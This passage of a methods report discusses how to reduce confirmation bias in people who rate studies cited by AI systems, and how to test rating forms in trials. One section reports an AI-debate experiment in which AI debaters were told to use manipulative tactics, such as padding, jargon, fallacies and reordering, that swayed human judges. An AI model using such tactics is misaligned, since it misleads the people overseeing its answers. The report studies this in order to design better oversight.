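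Choosing raters with moderate views is another option. Boonprakong, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Susceptibility Factors of Confirmation Bias in News Feed Reading*, asked people to rank headlines, recall a news feed and judge the reliability of short messages on divisive issues. Confirmation bias was greater among people with strong political beliefs and among people who put less effort into thinking. The finding about effort conflicts with the British study in the first section, where links between reflection and motivated reasoning were probably small. Selecting raters by their beliefs therefore seems more promising than selecting them by thinking style.

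Boonprakong and colleagues also found more bias when content took a strong stance on an issue, and they suggest that social media platforms reduce such language. A rating form can describe a study in neutral terms, but it should not soften the claim being rated. A study may support the claim that a policy "might" raise murder rates without supporting the claim that it does.

### Showing raters an opposing case written by an AI

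For most studies, nobody has written an opponent's criticism for raters to read, but an AI system could write one for every source. Research on AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, gives some idea of how this might work. Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI debate helps people assess controversial claims.

However, the more persuasive side may not be the one with better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 369 people. Each person read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative tactic: it gave an extra supporting reason to make its case longer, used unnecessary jargon, argued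 fallaciously, or rearranged its points to exploit first impressions. The tactics favoured the true side in some debates and the false side in others.

On average, a tactic shifted judgements towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the side that spoke first 67 per cent of the time when that side used the tactic and 50 per cent of the time when the other side did. The average shift is half of that difference because it compares one side using a tactic with neither side using it. The four tactics had similar estimated effects, but no single tactic's effect was statistically significant.

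The figure may be higher than ordinary AI writing would produce, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the tactic swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also told the AI debaters to use the tactics, so the experiment does not show how often an AI system would use them unprompted.

People were right more often when the true side spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). Order may not explain this large gap, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. An organisation that shows raters a case for and against a source should still vary the order at random, since this takes no extra effort.

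The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a tactic chose that side less often than others did (48 against 63 per cent). This difference may not mean that warning raters about rhetorical tricks would help, because the researchers asked about tactics only after people had decided, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it manipulative.

Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Careful readers may have noticed the physical evidence and also reasoned better in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that directing people's attention to that evidence would help. Still, it is a reason to design rating forms so that raters point to the evidence before they give a verdict.

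None of these judges had a reason to prefer one suspect, and the researchers deliberately left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an opposing case would narrow the congeniality gap. A case that only attacked the source would tend to lower every score. If an organisation tries the idea, the AI system should describe one strength and one weakness of the study's methods, in plain language and at a fixed length, without arguing for a verdict.

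### Two-point scales and criteria chosen in advance

The number of points on a scale can affect how much raters' beliefs influence their scores. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, studied a platform where customers hire workers for jobs in their homes. Under a five-star scale, non-white workers received lower ratings and earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned for the same work. In data with 69,971 observations, the racial discrimination disappeared after the company replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

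The company did not assign customers to the scales at random, but a preregistered experiment with 652 people supported the result. The two-point scale made the most difference among people with racist beliefs. Botelho and colleagues think the scale makes people focus on whether the work was good or bad, so their beliefs influence the rating less.

The same might happen with evidence, but this is an inference, and the experiments by Stein and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. Their participants could only classify each message as true or false, yet the partisan gap was still large.

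A two-point "yes" or "no" scale can hide a small bias or magnify it. Suppose a rater privately scores congenial studies one point higher than equally good uncongenial ones on a five-point scale, and a score of 3 or more counts as support ("yes"). A strong study gets 5 if it is congenial and 4 if not, but both scores become "yes", so the gap disappears. A borderline study gets 3 if it is congenial and 2 if not, and these become "yes" and "no", the largest difference the two-point scale allows. Whether the average gap shrinks depends on how many studies are close to the cutoff.

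The two-point scale also discards information about how strong a study is. It works better for rating support than for rating quality, because a passage either supports every part of a claim or does not, whereas quality is a matter of degree. An organisation can later convert five-point quality scores to two points, but not the reverse.

Using a form with the same questions, chosen in advance, for every study makes it harder for raters to switch standards to suit their views, as experienced councillors did in Denmark. If funding matters, for example, the form should include a question about it for every study, so that raters do not raise it only against studies they dislike.

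Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues mention research on courts in which checklists and a structured review of several factors made different judges' decisions more alike. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since judges who agree may share a bias. A rater can also apply a fixed criterion unevenly, for instance by accepting a small sample in one study and objecting to a sample of the same size in another.

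### The five remedies compared

The times in the following table are rough estimates for a rater who spends about a minute on each source. A ten-minute self-affirmation writing exercise before a two-hour session adds only about five seconds per source. The objections to self-affirmation are that the evidence for it is weak and that its purpose has to be disguised.

| Remedy | How directly researchers tested it on evidence ratings | Extra time per source | Effect of repetition | Main risk | Place in the form |
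|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-affirmation | A few small experiments, one of which measured the gap | About 5 seconds | Probably weakens as raters learn its purpose | Misleading raters about the exercise | Leave out |
| Accuracy prompt | Mostly on sharing or judging headlines | 1 or 2 seconds | Raters may stop noticing it | Adds nothing to a form that already asks about accuracy | One line in the opening instructions |
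| Consider-the-opposite | Directly, with conflicting results in 1984 and 2023 | 5 to 10 seconds | Raters may answer automatically | Scores may drift towards the middle | Just before the verdict |
| Perspective taking | No direct test; mostly on attitudes to policies | 20 seconds or more to read a criticism | Little sign that it carries over to new topics | An opponent's arguments may seem weaker | Optional, as a short criticism beside the study |
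| Accountability | Once on reading performance figures, with opposite results for citizens and politicians | None on most sources, several minutes on the few that a reviewer checks | Depends on whether reviewers really ask | Committed raters may defend their side | Opening instructions, before the first source |

Only consider-the-opposite and accountability seem worth building into the form for every rater. Neither has strong evidence behind it, but both are compatible with honest instructions, and each addresses a specific weakness in how people judge evidence. An accuracy reminder can stay in the instructions because it adds almost no work.

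### A rating form for one cited study

The opening instructions could read: "Judge each study by how the researchers did it and what it reports. A reviewer may ask how you reached any of your answers. The reviewer will check whether your reasons fit the study, whichever side it supports." This wording follows Lerner and Tetlock's advice on when accountability helps. Raters who have campaigned publicly on a topic should not rate studies about it, since they may respond as the Danish councillors did.

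The form has two screens. For the study of neighbouring states, the first screen contains only a description of the method and a question about quality. The second shows the AI system's claim, that the death penalty makes murder more common, and the passage it cites. Neither screen shows an AI verdict or another rater's score.

| Screen and field | Wording | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Criteria | "Are the states in each pair similar enough to compare? Are there enough pairs?" | Yes or no to each | Inference from research on judges |
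| 1. Quality | "How well could a study like this show whether the death penalty affects murder?" | 1 to 5 | Inference: raters cannot favour a result they have not seen |
| 2. Evidence | "Select up to three sentences that bear most strongly on the claim, for or against it." | Click on sentences | Current practice; any effect on bias is an inference |
| 2. Opposite result | "Suppose the study had found the opposite. Would it then support the opposite claim?" | Yes or no | Adapted from the 1984 question, which has conflicting results |
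| 2. Support | "If the passage is accurate, does it support every part of the claim?" | Yes or no | Current practice; the benefit of two points is an inference from customer ratings |
| 2. Other doubts | "Do you know of anything else that makes you doubt the study or the claim?" | Yes or no, with an optional comment | Inference |

The first screen asks about the death penalty's effect without mentioning the claim. The AI system cited the study in support of the claim, so a rater who saw the claim could guess the study's result. Someone has to separate the method from the results for every source, which an AI system could do with a person checking a sample. Raters will still recognise some famous studies. They may also have a good reason to change their quality score after seeing the results, such as impossible numbers. The form should then record both scores, so that the organisation can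 see whether raters lower their scores more often for studies that conflict with their views.

Rating forms can ask raters to select sentences before giving a verdict, as in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025). Its annotators choose up to three sentences with the strongest evidence for or against a claim, then score how well that evidence supports it. This order also fits the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, whose results favoured writing down reasons before taking a position. A reviewer can ask about the selected sentences, and raters do not have to write an argument for every source.

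For example, a rater opposes the death penalty and so finds the claim agreeable. They see that the passage reports more murders in eight of the ten death-penalty states, and are about to accept this as support. For the next question, they imagine that those eight states had fewer murders instead. They would not accept that as proof that the death penalty prevents murder, because the states might differ in other ways. The same objection applies to the real result, so they answer "no" when asked whether the passage supports the claim.

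A rater who answered "no" about the opposite result and "yes" about the real one would leave a visible sign of a double standard. The form should not block such answers, because some claims have no exact opposite and the difference may be justified. Raters might also learn to make the two answers match without thinking about either.

Raters can use the last field to record what they know or suspect without letting it affect their answer about support. An expert who knows that the states changed how they count murders could mention it there. The comment is optional whichever answer a rater gives, so neither answer requires more work.

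Suppose that selecting sentences takes 12 seconds and the opposite-result question takes 8. The other fields replace questions that raters would have answered anyway. For 10,000 ratings, the cost is

$$10{,}000 \times 20\ \text{seconds} = 200{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 56\ \text{hours}$$

At 18 dollars an hour, the base rate that Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues paid their judges, this comes to 1,000 dollars, or 3,000 dollars if three people rate each source. People in the emissions experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, so an extra 20 seconds per table would have made that part of the task about 40 per cent longer.

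Accountability adds no field to the form, but somebody has to carry out the reviews. If a reviewer spends five minutes discussing each of 200 ratings, or 2 per cent of 10,000, with the person who gave it, the conversations take about 33 hours of paid time for the two people combined. Reading a 150-word opposing case for every rating would take more than 60 hours, even at 400 words a minute, the speed above which Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues excluded readers.

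If the budget does not cover all of this, an organisation should cut the opposing case first, because it takes the most time and has the least direct evidence behind it. The opposite-result question takes about 22 of the 56 hours, and an organisation should keep it only if it makes a difference in a trial with its own raters. Hiding the result while raters judge the method takes little of their time and, unlike the other changes, does not depend on them noticing their own bias or wanting to correct it.

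## Testing a remedy on a group of raters

An organisation can test a new rating form by giving it to a random half of its raters while the others keep the old one. If the form works, its users will show a smaller congeniality gap and tell sound studies from flawed ones at least as well as the others. The trial has to measure both, because a form can narrow the gap just by making raters reluctant to give high or low scores. The main practical obstacle is sample size. A few dozen raters are enough to detect a large improvement, but most remedies seem to have small effects.

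### Recording views and preparing the studies

Raters should give their opinion on each topic some weeks before the trial, in a survey that also covers unrelated topics. A one-week gap was probably enough in the study by Beck and colleagues, whose participants had already completed a median of 523 tasks on the platform, but an organisation's own raters may remember an internal survey for longer.

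Asking raters for their views after the task is riskier because the task can affect their answers. Khan, Dang and Mack (2014), in *The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments*, had 130 women at an American university judge a man from a transcript and then measured their views on gender roles. On a scale from 0 to 5, where higher scores meant more traditional views, women who had read an ambiguous remark by the man averaged 2.06 and those who had read a rude one averaged 1.79. The difference is small and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.04), but a shift like this could cause some raters' views to be misclassified.

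The organisation then prepares mirrored studies, which should be identical except that their results are opposite. For the study of neighbouring states, one version would report more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs, and the other would report fewer in eight of the ten.

To measure discernment, the organisation also needs studies for which it knows the right answer. It can make a flawed copy of each version, for example by adding that the researchers chose the ten pairs after looking at the murder rates. The original clearly deserves a higher quality score than the flawed copy, even though nobody can say whether it deserves a 4 or a 5. Known answers are easier to create for the question of support. The passage fully supports the claim that eight of the ten death-penalty states had more murders, but not the claim that executions caused them.

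Each rater sees only one of the four versions of a study, chosen at random, because anyone who saw two would probably guess what the trial was about. With 16 studies, a rater could see four in each version (sound and congenial, sound and uncongenial, flawed and congenial, or flawed and uncongenial).

The organisation should first try out the known-answer items on a few people. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, the AI system's figure for one company was correct, but to recognise this, participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent got it right. An item this hard mostly measures specialist knowledge and is unlikely to reveal any difference between two forms.

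Raters should know in advance that some sources are test items, though not which ones. The organisation also has to keep the invented studies out of its real data and tell raters afterwards which studies were invented.

### Comparing the two forms

A computer should assign raters to the forms at random, separately within each camp, so that both groups contain the same mix of views. Both groups should also work during the same weeks, because an outside event can change ratings. Partway through one of the experiments in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), which took place at Ohio State University, the university's football team lost to its rival Michigan. The students were judging a speaker who had worked at Michigan, and the results after the defeat were so different that the researchers analysed them separately. If an organisation tested its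 old form in spring and its new one in autumn, a notorious murder in between could similarly affect ratings of death penalty studies.

The effect of the new form is the difference between two gaps:

$$\Delta_G = (\bar{C}_{\text{new}} - \bar{U}_{\text{new}}) - (\bar{C}_{\text{old}} - \bar{U}_{\text{old}})$$

$\bar{C}$ and $\bar{U}$ are a group's average ratings of congenial and uncongenial studies, so a negative $\Delta_G$ means that the gap is smaller with the new form. The change in discernment has the same structure, with sound studies ($\bar{S}$) and flawed ones ($\bar{F}$):

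$$\Delta_D = (\bar{S}_{\text{new}} - \bar{F}_{\text{new}}) - (\bar{S}_{\text{old}} - \bar{F}_{\text{old}})$$

The comparison should use the answers that the organisation will act on. If the new form hides a study's result until raters have scored its quality, the gap in quality scores should almost automatically be close to zero. The trial then needs to test whether the bias has moved to the question of support, where the gap is the difference between two percentages of "yes" answers.

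The following table shows why $\Delta_G$ is not enough. Its ratings are invented and use a five-point quality scale. Form A moves every rating halfway towards the midpoint of 3, while form B makes raters less biased.

| Average rating | Old form | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, congenial | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Sound, uncongenial | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Flawed, congenial | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
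| Flawed, uncongenial | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Congeniality gap | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sound minus flawed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Both forms have a $\Delta_G$ of −0.4, so both seem to have halved the bias. But form A also halved the gap between the scores for sound and flawed studies ($\Delta_D$ = −1.0), while form B left that gap unchanged ($\Delta_D$ = 0).

Suppose the organisation rejects any study with an average below 2.5. Under the old form, it rejects flawed studies when raters dislike the conclusion and accepts them when raters like it. Form A changes none of these decisions. Under form B, the organisation rejects the flawed studies whether raters like the conclusion or not.

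A remedy can reduce bias without changing discernment. In another experiment by Petty and colleagues, 120 students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speech made either strong or weak arguments, and the speaker had either praised or insulted the students' university. The warning described earlier removed the influence of students' feelings about the speaker, but the strength of the arguments mattered about equally with and without the warning. The warning seems to have led students to adjust their answers without examining the arguments more closely.

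### How many raters a trial needs

The simplest analysis calculates one gap for each rater and compares the averages of the two groups. The effect size *d* is then the change in the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the raters' gaps. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With a two-sided 5 per cent threshold, the number of raters in each group is roughly

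$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of raters needed. The exact figures below come from *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, a reference table from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

| Effect size (*d*) | Raters per group, 80% power | Raters per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 85 |
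| 0.3 | 175 | 234 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 525 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 2,096 |

In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, payment reduced the partisan gap by a *d* of 0.28. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 200 raters per group. Planning for a much larger effect from a sentence or two on a form would be unwise.

Organisations also should not trust their intuition about sample size. Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research*, asked 214 published psychologists how many people in total a two-group study needs to detect a *d* of 0.2. Their average answer was 216, but the correct figure is 788, and 95 per cent guessed too low.

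Having each person rate both congenial and uncongenial studies does not necessarily reduce the number of raters needed, because the trial still compares different people. In the simulations in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019), detecting an effect of 0.4 that occurs in one group but not the other took 100 people per group, the same as a simple comparison of two groups.

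Measuring everyone's gap on the old form before the trial can reduce the number of raters needed. In Brysbaert's simulations, adjusting for earlier scores reduced that number from 100 to 80 per group when earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.5. A trial with twice as many raters on one form as on the other needs about 20 per cent more people overall than one with equal groups.

Showing that an effect is smaller than 0.2 in either direction requires a larger sample, about 430 people per group by Brysbaert's calculation. So does checking for effects within one camp. Capillera (2025), in *Selective Information Processing*, registered a German field trial of online lessons about two common reasoning errors, with 1,000 people per condition. The full sample can detect a *d* as small as 0.125, but a quarter of it can detect only effects of 0.251 or larger.

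### More ratings from each person

Having each person rate more studies makes their gap less noisy. Suppose a rater scores $m$ congenial and $m$ uncongenial studies. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of raters' true gaps and $\sigma$ is the random variation in a single rating, the standard deviation of the measured gaps is

$$SD(G) = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}}$$

In the next table, $\tau$ is 0.5 points, $\sigma$ is 1 point and the new form reduces the average gap by 0.3 points. These values are invented, and an organisation would have to estimate its own from existing ratings.

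| Studies on each side | SD of gaps | *d* | Raters per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 393 | 786 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 132 | 1,056 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 89 | 1,424 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 67 | 2,144 |

Using four studies on each side instead of one reduces the number of raters needed by two thirds, but going from eight to 16 reduces it by only a quarter. Even with unlimited ratings from each person, the trial would need about 45 raters per group, because people differ in how biased they are. Brysbaert warns that ratings may gain less from repetition than reaction times do, since people tend to rate the same item consistently. Repetition helps most when a person's ratings vary a lot for reasons unrelated to bias.

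An organisation that split 40 raters into two groups of 20 could detect only effects of about *d* = 0.9 or larger. To detect smaller effects, it could join with other organisations or recruit people online, but an accountability message that worked online had no detectable effect on managers at work.

The trial also needs enough different studies. If it used only four and the new form happened to suit one of them, adding raters would give a more precise estimate for those four studies but would not show whether the form works on others. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend a statistical model that treats both the people and the items as samples from larger populations. For a trial of rating forms, it could be

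$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{ij} + \beta_2 N_i + \beta_3 C_{ij}N_i + r_{ij} + s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for study $j$. $C_{ij}$ is 1 if the study is congenial to that rater and 0 if not, and $N_i$ is 1 if the rater uses the new form. $\beta_1$ is the gap under the old form and $\beta_3$ is the change in the gap, the same quantity as $\Delta_G$. The term $r_{ij}$ allows some raters to be harsher or more biased than others. The term $s_{ij}$ allows some studies to be better, to provoke more bias or to respond more to the new form. The remaining term, $e_{ij}$, is random error.

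Brysbaert and Stevens also show why effect sizes from experiments with different numbers of items are hard to compare. In data from 1,020 people who responded to 420 words, a hint shown just before each word sped up responses by about 16 milliseconds. Averaging each person's responses over 20 words gave a *d* of 0.19, while averaging over all 420 gave 0.87, although the hint had the same effect on speed. An organisation should therefore report the change in the gap in points on the scale as well as *d*.

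### Overcorrection

If raters overcorrect and start to favour studies they dislike, $\Delta_G$ alone can make this look like a success. If the gap was 0.8 under the old form and −0.8 under the new one, $\Delta_G$ is −1.6, but the raters are as biased as before, in the opposite direction. The organisation has to check the new gap in each camp separately, because overcorrection in one camp can cancel out remaining bias in the other.

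Petty and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in an experiment in which 56 students read a speaker's argument about new exams. Among unwarned students who expected the exams to affect them personally and had little to distract them, liking for the speaker made almost no difference to their opinion. Similar students who were warned not to let their liking influence them were more persuaded by a speaker who had insulted their university than by one who had praised it, apparently because they corrected for a bias they did not have. The evidence is thin, since each of the eight conditions had only about seven students, but raters who are already fair could respond to a warning in the same way.

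Khan and colleagues found a similar reversal in the experiment with the transcript, in which a male student responds to a woman's mediocre grades. He either asks whether she has considered a tutor, which could be helpful or condescending, or rudely suggests an easier subject. Half of the women had read an instruction to watch for anything that might bias their answers and adjust for it. Without the instruction, women with more traditional views of gender rated the man who mentioned a tutor more favourably than other women did. With it, they rated him less favourably (*p* = 0.047). Traditional women clearly overcorrected, while the change among egalitarian women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

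When the remark was plainly rude, neither the women's views nor the instruction made a detectable difference. Overcorrection may therefore be most likely when the evidence is ambiguous, and a trial that used only clearly sound and clearly flawed studies could miss it. Some of the mirrored studies should be of middling quality, even though nobody knows their correct scores.

Strong feelings may keep a warning from working. The warning had no effect on the students whom Petty and colleagues tested after the football defeat, and these students reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker. The researchers suspect that people may not correct for a dislike that is very strong or seems justified. A form that works for raters with mild opinions might not help the most committed ones, so the analysis should also check whether the effect depends on how strongly raters hold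 their views.

### Changes over several sessions

Most of the experiments on these remedies measured people once, soon after the remedy, so they provide little evidence about raters who have used a form for months. People speed up with practice. In the emissions task, participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, although part of the gap may be due to differences between the tables. After answering the same question about opposite results 200 times, a rater may click without imagining those results.

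The organisation should therefore measure the gap again, for example in the fifth and tenth sessions, with new mirrored studies each time. The control group has to continue, because raters on the old form may also change with experience. If the new form's effect wears off, $\Delta_G$ will move back towards zero.

Showing that an effect has faded takes many more raters than showing that it exists. Showing that it has fallen by half means detecting a difference half as large as the original effect, between two estimates that each contain error. This could require eight times as many raters, though fewer if each person's gap is stable from session to session. The organisation needs to know whether the form still works after raters have become used to it, so it is more practical to decide in advance that the tenth session is the main test.

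Response times are hard to interpret as a sign of habituation. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and the total time they spent, although time predicted accuracy once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Identical answers to every item are a clearer warning sign.

Written justifications can also become routine if raters learn that "small sample, no control group" satisfies any reviewer. To check, the organisation can remove study names from a batch of comments and ask a colleague to match each comment to its study. If the colleague does little better than chance, the comments are boilerplate. The organisation can also count how many comments on the flawed studies mention the planted fault. A rater who complains about sample size when the researchers chose their pairs after seeing the results has probably not read the study closely.

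### Dropout and guessing the purpose

A longer form may drive some raters away, and the ones who leave may be the most biased. Suppose each group starts with 100 raters, 20 with a gap of 2 points and 80 with a gap of 0.5, for an average of 0.8. If ten of the most biased raters give up on the new form, the average of the rest falls to 0.67, even though nobody's ratings have changed. The organisation should compare how many people leave each group, which camp they belong to and how large their gaps were before the trial. It should also keep the ratings people gave before leaving, and analyse everyone in the group they were originally assigned to.

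Raters who guess the purpose of the trial may give the ratings they think the organisation wants, for example by raising their scores for uncongenial studies only when they suspect a test. The invented studies are harder to spot when they are mixed with ordinary work. At the end, the organisation can ask raters what they thought the trial was about and which sources they thought were test items. If the gap shrinks only among raters who guessed correctly, the improvement may not extend to their normal work, although those raters may also differ from the rest in other ways.

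Asking raters whether they tried to be fair is less useful than measuring how a remedy affects their judgments. Petty and colleagues asked students to rate from 1 to 11 how hard they had tried to ignore their feelings about the speaker. Students who had not been warned averaged 6.9, not far below the 8.2 of those who had, yet the warning changed how the speaker affected students' opinions.
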